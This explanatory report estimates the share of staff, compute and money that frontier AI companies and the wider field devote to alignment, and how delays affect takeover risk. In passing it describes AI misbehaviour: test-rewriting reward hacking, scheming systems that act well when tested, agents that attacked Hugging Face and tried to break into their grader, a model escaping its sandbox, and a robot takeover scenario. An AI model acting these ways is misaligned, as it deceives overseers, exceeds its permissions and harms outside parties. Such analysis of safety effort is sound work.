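# How much AI development effort goes to alignment, and how extra time and effort could change the risk

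## How much alignment work gets done before AI becomes dangerous

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do a good deal of this research themselves, but most of their staff, money and computing power goes to their main business of making AI systems more capable, and a small part goes to alignment. Whether that part is enough depends on how much good alignment research exists by the time somebody builds a system that could do catastrophic harm.

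The problem arises because developers train an AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training rewards whatever they can measure. For example, a misaligned system asked to repair software so that it passes its tests might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes. A colleague who reads the changes will catch that. But if the task is a 400-page analysis of whether the company's next AI system is safe, perhaps no one has the time or skill to catch a similar problem.

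Scheming is a more serious problem than such a shortcut. A scheming AI system appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If it helps train its successor, it might do honest work on every part its overseers inspect and plant its own goals in the parts they skip. Ordinary testing is weak against scheming because the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

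Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems seize lasting control from humans against humans' will. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described a scenario in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other and are delighted to have it, and then the robots take power by force.

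Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, recorded in August 2026, Greenblatt's median guess was that AI systems able to match the best human AI researchers would make roughly four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. He compared five years of progress to the gap between GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and Mythos 5, an Anthropic model of 2026.

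Handoff is the point at which humans leave safety research, and the decisions about it, to AI systems. Before handoff, a company's staff might use AI to write safety tests, then decide for themselves whether to train the next model. After it, AI systems design the tests, judge the results and make that decision. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats handoff as hard to avoid once AI systems work too fast for human labour to compete. It sets two conditions for surviving it: the systems must not be scheming, and they must do careful, competent work on confusing questions where nobody can check the answer. An AI system could meet the first condition and still fail the second.

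Handoff can come before takeoff, during it, or after a long wait. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, delays both. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China jointly stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, once systems are about as able as the most gifted humans. They keep those systems in guarded data centres, set them to work on alignment, and hand over to them only when they trust them, perhaps around 2040. In a rushed version, a company would hand off within months, using whatever alignment methods it had by then.

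### From a share of effort to a level of risk

The link between what companies spend and how much danger remains begins with a multiplication:

alignment research done = share of effort × total effort per year × years until dangerous systems arrive

How much of the alignment problem that research solves then depends on its quality and allocation (how well people direct the effort at the problems that matter most). The takeover risk comes from whatever is still unsolved when dangerous systems arrive.

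"Share of effort" can mean a share of staff, money or computing power, which can differ widely within one company. A team with 5% of the researchers might have 1% of the computing power, so its members would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. The share also depends on what counts as alignment work. A company that sells a coding assistant will try to stop it from cheating on tests even if nobody there worries about AI takeover, because customers complain. Safety-relevant alignment work is the work a company does to reduce the risk of catastrophe, beyond what it would do anyway to make its products work. A count that includes the product fixes will give a much larger share than one that leaves them out, though both may be accurate.

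Even an exact share is of little use by itself. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, 50 on alignment and 950 on capabilities. If it doubles in size and keeps its alignment share at 5%, it has 100 people on alignment, who do twice as much work per year, and 1,900 on capabilities. If we assume for simplicity that dangerous systems arrive after 9,500 researcher-years of capabilities work, the company reaches that point in ten years at its original size and in five at double the size. In both cases, it has done 500 researcher-years of alignment work by then.

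| Imaginary company | Years until dangerous systems | Alignment work by then, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers, 5% on alignment | 10 | 500 |
| 2,000 researchers, 5% on alignment | 5 | 500 |
| 1,000 researchers, 10% on alignment | about 10.6 | about 1,056 |
| 1,000 researchers, 5%, with a two-year halt to capability work; alignment team unchanged | 12 | 600 |
| The same halt, with all 1,000 on alignment while it lasts | 12 | 2,500 |

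If alignment gets a fixed share *s* of the work, and reaching dangerous systems takes an amount *C* of capability work, then the alignment work done by that point is *C* × *s* / (1 − *s*). The size of the company doesn't affect this total. A larger share increases it, and so does a delay, meaning a deliberate postponement of more capable systems. How much a delay adds depends heavily on what the capability researchers do in the meantime. In the last two rows, halts of equal length add 100 and 2,000 researcher-years.

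In real companies, capability progress comes from computing power as well as from researchers, and a capability researcher who moves to alignment for two years will not immediately be as useful there as a specialist. In the first two rows, five years of work by 100 people is also not equivalent to ten years of work by 50, because some research steps need the results of earlier ones. For example, nobody can find out whether a training method removes hidden goals until somebody has a test that detects them. Such research needs serial time, and extra people working in parallel can replace only some of it.

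No single company controls when dangerous AI systems arrive, because any developer could build them. A company that halts for two years therefore gains two years only if its nearest rival is at least that far behind or also stops. Lead time is the time that a developer or a group of states can spend on safety before rivals overtake it or force it to move on. A company that uses its lead time this way gives up some of its competitive position. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

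Which problems researchers work on can matter more than all of this. If fifty researchers spent a decade making chatbots more polite, they would put in 500 researcher-years and learn almost nothing about scheming.

A fault that is harmless in a weak AI system can be disastrous in a more capable one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about an incident earlier that year, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. On that view, an unsolved alignment problem does little harm for years and then a great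 deal within a short span of capability growth. The deadline for alignment work is therefore the arrival of dangerous systems rather than a fixed calendar date.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI systems now do part of AI research, which complicates the calculation because the "researchers" in the table no longer have to be people. In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If AI labour is split between capabilities and alignment in the same proportions as before, it increases the amount of work done per month but shortens the time available.

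Developers have begun to deliberately increase the time available for alignment work and the share of their effort that goes to it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic said on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It is also moving dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for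 part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the time gained is somewhat less than the length of the delay.

The leaders of both companies want some form of further restraint. Amodei's September essay makes the most direct case for time, claiming that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment. He does not want a full stop, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's delay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

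### What can be counted and what people have to judge

Only the inputs to the chain can be counted, and only roughly. An outsider can try to estimate how many people a company employs on alignment, or how much computing power they use, but the estimate depends on what the company discloses and what it counts as safety-relevant work. For example, the news of Anthropic's staff moves gave counts of people, "dozens" and "more than 100". To work out the share of technical staff on alignment, an outsider would also need to know how many technical staff the company has and how many of them already worked on alignment. The moves also cover security and safeguards.

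The number of years until dangerous systems arrive is a forecast. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt predicted full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and gave a median of around 2033 for AI that beats humans at every job. Others expect these milestones sooner or much later, which would change the number of years used in the multiplication.

It is even harder to estimate how much of the alignment problem a given amount of research solves. Capability researchers can use scores to measure their progress. In Greenblatt's example, a team trying to train a model to a given standard twice as fast can see when it is halfway there. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure for systems that do not exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on a later model that can tell when it is being tested.

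The size of the whole problem is also unknown. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argued that alignment is "not clearly trivial" but is likely to be tractable. It interpreted the evidence as showing that existing training methods can, at least under ideal circumstances, adequately align early systems of roughly human generality without a deep breakthrough. It also argued that researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a particular attempt will succeed. A developer might therefore solve the problem without being able to tell for sure that it had.

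The value of extra effort depends largely on how much work alignment takes. If it takes 300 researcher-years, the imaginary company does enough with a 5% share, and a delay adds only reassurance. If it takes 50,000, the company falls far short in every row of the table. If it takes 2,000, the company finishes in time only with the two-year halt and everyone on alignment. People who disagree about the value of a delay may differ only on how many researcher-years alignment takes.

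Any estimate of the risk is also a judgement, because no AI takeover has ever happened and there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes a company can build far more capable systems safely, or would notice in time if it could not. Any percentage for takeover risk is open to the same question of why anyone should believe it, whether it comes from one person's judgement or from a model whose builder had to assume how difficult alignment is.

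## The share of effort inside frontier AI companies

An outsider could use public evidence to defend an estimate that 0.5% of OpenAI's research staff work on alignment, or that 13% do. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about which work to count.

### What counts as alignment work

People disagree about whether five kinds of work count as alignment. One is fixing reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Engineers have to fix it when it spoils a training run. Another is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down forbidden requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. Other researchers design tests for scheming. Information security staff stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with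 the model.

Under a broad definition, all five count as safety work. The narrow definition includes only safety-relevant alignment work, so it excludes fixes for reward hacking that the product needs anyway. It also excludes most refusal training, which companies need to avoid lawsuits over answers such as bomb recipes, and information security, which protects the model from theft but doesn't change its goals.

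Imagine a company with 1,000 technical staff, 150 of whom do one of these five jobs:

| Activity | Staff under the broad definition | Staff under the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reward hacking that spoils training runs | 30 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 40 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 15 |
| Tests for scheming | 10 | 10 |
| Information security | 55 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 25 |
| Share of technical staff | 15% | 2.5% |

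Real jobs don't divide this neatly. An interpretability team might spend half its time finding out why a model gives customers wrong answers, which is product work. Work on reward hacking can also fall into either category. Patching broken tests so that a training run can continue is commercially necessary, while studying whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also becomes more deceptive elsewhere is narrow alignment work.

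The line also moves over time. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher who worked on stopping AI agents from attacking outside companies was preparing for a problem that few customers had noticed. Now any company that sells agents has a strong commercial reason to solve it. The narrow share can therefore fall while useful work increases. The narrow share is still worth measuring, because companies will fix product problems whether or not anyone worries about takeover, and it indicates what a company will spend on dangers that don't yet cost it money.

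### Staff

The widest count of safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. A Bloomberg columnist asked it to investigate after the companies declined to give her numbers, according to her column, which Mint reprinted in 2026 as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

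Glass.ai used a very broad definition that included alignment researchers, people who work on security, and people who try to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. But a search of public profiles will miss employees who write little about their jobs online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one.

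Glass.ai found 119 people working on safety at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across all its key teams. The company has around 3,000 employees, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, which The Information updated in May 2026, so 119 would be about 4%. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the share would be about 8%.

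Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in 2026 at the trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to the courtroom report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Tetley (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to grow to about 8,000 by the end of the year. On these figures, about 4.4% of employees work on safety, and OpenAI would need around 355 safety staff by the end of the year to keep the same share.

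Kolter also listed the teams he was counting. The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team handles the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, and the model policy team writes the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The others are an alignment team and teams that carry out investigations. Any company with a popular chatbot would need much of this work, so 200 is a broad count.

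A narrower count is less than a tenth as large. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 15 full-time people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. It covers teams that work full time on technical AI safety or interpretability, and its author inferred some of the numbers from the companies' published research. The count will miss people who publish nothing or spend only part of their week on safety.

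The OpenAI figure fits an earlier account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from the company in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area. By August, he said, only about 16 were left, as people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and gave a rough number from memory, but he knew the teams and was counting people concerned with future AI systems rather than the current product.

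Google DeepMind had a workforce of about 4,000, according to the Bloomberg columnist, so the narrow count of 30 would be 0.75% of that. The broad count can only be estimated by subtraction. *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned web commentary on the column, gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Subtracting these and Anthropic's 119 from the total of 373 leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind, or a little over 1%. Nobody has confirmed that breakdown, so it deserves little weight. Google DeepMind says it has an "extensive team" working on safety across the company, and xAI did not answer the columnist's emails.

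Glass.ai did not cover Meta, and there appears to be no public estimate of Meta's safety staff under either definition.

A small headcount doesn't prove that a company gets little done. The columnist complains that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document on how its AI system Claude should behave. But she also notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of the work on protein folding that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. Perhaps 30 good alignment researchers can also do a lot. However, the protein team could check its predictions against structures that biologists had already measured, and alignment researchers have no such check.

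### Computing power and money

The best figure for computing power comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed three measures to let the public follow what happens inside AI developers: the share of research that AI systems do themselves, how well humans oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development led by AI systems took about 12%, and the two categories may overlap because AI systems can also do safety research.

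The 6% is safety's share of research computing power, which excludes the computing power used to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a frontier developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If serving customers took half of Anthropic's computing power, safety's 6% of the research share would be 3% of the company's total.

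A single week is also a short period to measure, because the total number of chips used for research changes as large training runs start and stop. If a training run used half of the research chips and the company switched those chips to serving customers when it ended, the safety share would double from 6% to 12%, even though the safety team was running the same experiments.

"Safety work" also covers more than alignment, so the share for alignment alone was probably below 6%. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, but outsiders may soon be able to check later estimates. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, and their job will include monitoring measurements like these. It also expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

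A larger number is available for OpenAI, but it measures safety monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that the company's new monitoring increases computing needs by about a fifth. If that overhead applies to each job OpenAI monitors, a job that used to need 100 units of computing power now needs 120, and about 17% of the new total goes to monitoring. Monitoring is valuable because it might catch an AI agent while it is breaking into another company. But running a monitor is closer to employing guards than to doing research, and it doesn't give the next model better goals. Monitoring therefore belongs in the broad share, and perhaps a little of it belongs in the narrow one.

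For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, there appears to be no public figure for computing power at all.

Even less is public about spending. None of the five companies appears to publish a budget for alignment or for safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but that could mean 5% or 30%, and it included informing the public and arguing for regulation.

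Alignment's share of a company's research budget should lie between its share of staff and its share of computing power. If a company spent 80% of that budget on chips and 20% on people, and alignment got 6% of the chips and 10% of the people, alignment would get 6.8% of the money. So at a company where chips are by far the largest expense, alignment's share of computing power is a better guide to its share of the money than its share of staff.

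| Company | Safety staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 of 4,500, or 4.4%, in 2026 (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*; Tetley); 15 on a narrow count in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | No public share for research; monitoring adds about 20% (Constantin) |
| Anthropic | 119 of about 3,000, or 4%, in 2026 (Mint; Palazzolo) | About 6% of research computing power in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes) |
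| Google DeepMind | 30 on a narrow count in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*); perhaps 50 on a broad count | No public figure |
| xAI | Two or three, unconfirmed (*Safety's rounding error*) | No public figure |
| Meta | No public figure | No public figure |

Even specialists with official access struggle to get basic information from these companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. A METR employee described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk, so METR couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could then redact whatever they chose. A question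 about how many people work on alignment might be ruled out, because it has no direct connection to the danger of any particular model.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known commitment to devote a share of effort to alignment when it announced a new team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. Their goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

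OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. Near the top, the company says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "this effort" sounds like the new team. Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence and says it expects many teams to contribute, so alignment work by any team at OpenAI could count.

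Both versions refer to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so buying more chips later would not change the amount. Neither version includes a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team, who said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year.

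The difference becomes very large at a company that is growing fast. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled that amount every year:

| Year | Total computing power | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

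Over the full four years, alignment would get about 5% of the computing power on the generous reading and 1.3% on the less generous one. The promise that most people remember as "20% for alignment" could therefore have meant a smaller share than the 6% of research computing power that Anthropic reported in 2026.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI didn't deliver even that, and that the team received far less than the promised amount in the company's regular quarterly budgets. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between budgets, but leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

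These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start, and if so, the conflict among OpenAI's leaders can't fully explain it.

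Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing a different approach to safety, one that would put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about making future, more powerful models safe. Some of that testing is narrow alignment work, but a company has to test its next product anyway.

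On the loosest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, because it had until July 2027 to give the computing power to other teams. There appears to be no public account of whether it has done so. At the 2026 trial, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and to another disbanded team, AGI Readiness. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News.

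### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers have asked for much more than OpenAI promised. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal concerns money, whereas OpenAI's promise concerned computing power. Because the proposal applies to the whole research budget, the amount for safety would grow with the company.

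A third would be between five and six times the 6% that Anthropic reported, if Anthropic's shares of money and computing power are similar to that figure. But "safety and ethical use" is a broad category, so the imaginary company with 1,000 technical staff could reach a third by moving 183 people from capability research into refusal training and information security, and still have only 25 people, or 2.5%, on narrow alignment work. A minimum-share rule gives companies a reason to stretch the definition, so the rule has to specify which work counts.

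A more recent proposal sets the minimum in computing power. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of it to go to customers and to transparent safety research. If other researchers can see what the chips are doing, a company will find it harder to pass off product work as safety research.

The source of the extra computing power also matters. If a company diverts it from capability research, dangerous systems arrive later, so alignment researchers get more time as well as more chips. They don't get that extra time if the company diverts it from serving customers, because capability research continues at the same speed.

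### The staff moves of late 2026

Anthropic's staff moves in November 2026 look like a large change in the share of its effort that goes to alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens of technical employees already reassigned came mainly from the teams for pre-training, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good results) and inference (running finished models). Another 100 or more were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. A total of about 150 people would be 5% of the 3,000 employees Anthropic had in May, and more than all the safety staff Glass.ai could find there. Many of them had been building new models, so the move also takes people away from capability work.

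However, much of the work Mathur describes is on security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

Better security can reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If a rival stole Anthropic's best model, it could catch up immediately, and Anthropic would lose the lead time it hoped to spend on alignment. But security doesn't count as alignment work under the narrow definition. A company would want to protect valuable secrets even if its models were perfectly aligned, and fixing a network vulnerability doesn't help anyone find out whether a model is scheming.

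Other parts of the programme are closer to alignment. Anthropic is improving its training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, to make its models better aligned. Some of this work will also make the models better products. Before using a major new algorithm in training, Anthropic now also assesses whether it would make a model harder to monitor. This is narrow alignment work, because customers don't ask for it and it could lead the company to give up an algorithm that would make its models more capable.

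Anthropic has not said how many people went to each kind of work. If a quarter of the 150 now do narrow alignment work, that adds about 38 people, or a little over 1% of the company's staff.

### A worked estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI is the easiest company to use for an estimate because both a broad and a narrow count of its safety staff are available. It is most useful to compare these counts with its research staff, since hiring salespeople doesn't change how a company divides its research. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, but there appears to be no public count of its researchers. If between a third and two thirds of employees work on research in a broad sense, including the engineers who build and run the training systems, its research staff numbers between 1,500 and 3,000.

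| Estimate | Safety staff | Research staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 40 | 2,250 | 1.8% |
| High | 200 | 1,500 | 13% |

The low estimate is probably too low. The count of 15 people dates from 2025, and OpenAI has grown quickly since then. It also misses anyone who does alignment work without publishing it.

The high estimate overstates the effort that goes to alignment because it includes all the teams that Kolter listed, some of which mostly do work that the product needs. Some of the 200 people, such as investigators and those who write policies for the models, may not be research staff, in which case they shouldn't be in the calculation.

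The middle estimate is a guess. Kolter named four teams and mentioned others that carry out investigations, and dividing the 200 people equally among five groups gives the alignment team 40. That number probably includes some people who spend their time making ChatGPT more pleasant to use and leaves out some on the preparedness team whose work belongs in the narrow count, so the errors partly cancel out. The share would be 1.1% with 25 people and 3.6% with 80.

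To devote 5% of its research staff to narrow alignment work, OpenAI would need about 110 people working only on that, more than half of everyone Kolter counted.

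## Alignment effort across the whole field

On a narrow count, most people who work on AI safety are outside the frontier AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which supplied the narrow figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists about 600 technical safety staff in the whole field, of whom 90 work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. The rest work at non-profits, universities, government institutes and smaller companies.

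### People

Stephen McAleese, who wrote that analysis, used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for organisations. He then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents worked on safety at each, counting two half-time people as one. His totals were about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

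Not all of the 600 do alignment research. They include people who study jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), staff at companies that sell AI security, and 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is the largest employer on the list.

McAleese made a similar count in 2022 and found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The technical field therefore doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. He also fitted a curve to the period from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year, which is probably too low because the curve appears to overstate the field's early size. His table gives each organisation a founding year and a single size, so he appears to have counted 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards.

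The main source of error is people McAleese missed. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list left out Chinese groups and academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety. He also overcounted in places. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

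If McAleese had used the broad count of 200 safety staff at OpenAI instead of his 15, the technical total would have been almost a third higher.

There appears to be no later count using the same method, though some organisations have grown. The UK AI Security Institute now says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure, although many of them test models rather than work on alignment.

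In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, compared 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He guessed the 100,000 figure, noting that 30,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2021.

The safety field has doubled since then, but machine learning as a whole has grown nearly as much. The three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 6,619 papers in 2023 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of 85%. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate, there were 185,000 in 2025, and the ratio was still about 1 to 300. Accepted papers are only a rough guide to the number of researchers, because each researcher may also be publishing more.

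### Papers

The largest count of AI safety papers comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University. ETO found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year.

To produce these numbers, analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, used them to label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. It ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. The classifier sometimes counts articles unrelated to safety, and the database leaves out work published only in Chinese and work that companies don't publish.

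ETO's definition is the biggest source of error for anyone interested in alignment. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. That includes alignment, but also work on bias in credit scoring, explanations of medical predictions and driverless cars' ability to recognise dirty road signs. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles shows how far this is from the narrow definition, since it includes Bosch, which makes car parts and home appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

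ETO has since moved its data forward a year, in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. It gives percentages of the world total for each country, from which the totals can be worked out: about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, among nearly 1.9 million on AI. Safety's share on these figures is 3%. The increase from 2% may be partly an effect of changes to the database, so growth within the new data is better evidence:

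| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |

Safety articles' share of all AI articles more than doubled in China and rose by about a quarter in the United States. In China, the number of safety articles grew to 4.65 times its earlier level, while the number of AI articles grew to 2.19 times.

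The rise is much steeper under a narrower definition of safety. A language model sorted every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by title and abstract, with fairness and general reliability in separate categories. Safety's share was 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. Most of the growth came from researchers with no known link to a safety organisation or funder. McAleese's method would miss many of them, so the number of people doing some safety research has probably grown faster than his count.

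But very little of this work is about AI systems that hide their goals. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the full set, 657 were on interpretability and only 34 on scheming and deception. Another nine were on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Conference counts understate such work because safety researchers often publish it as reports or blog posts instead. Even so, the share of effort that goes to preventing takeover is far smaller than the 8% share of papers that are on safety.

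### Money

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

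Manifund, a platform that itself makes AI safety grants, covers 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The amounts listed add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Manifund drew the figures from public statements, grant databases and private conversations, and warns that some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

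Double counting is a smaller problem than the uncertainty of the 2026 figures, some of which are targets. The $200 million entry for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The entry for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is $250 million. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Without the OpenAI Foundation's entry and with Longview's halved, the total is still $1.5 billion.

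Only part of this money pays for alignment research. One fund devoted entirely to alignment, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The total is roughly $35 million, or about 2% of the $1.85 billion. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and other backers then joined. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

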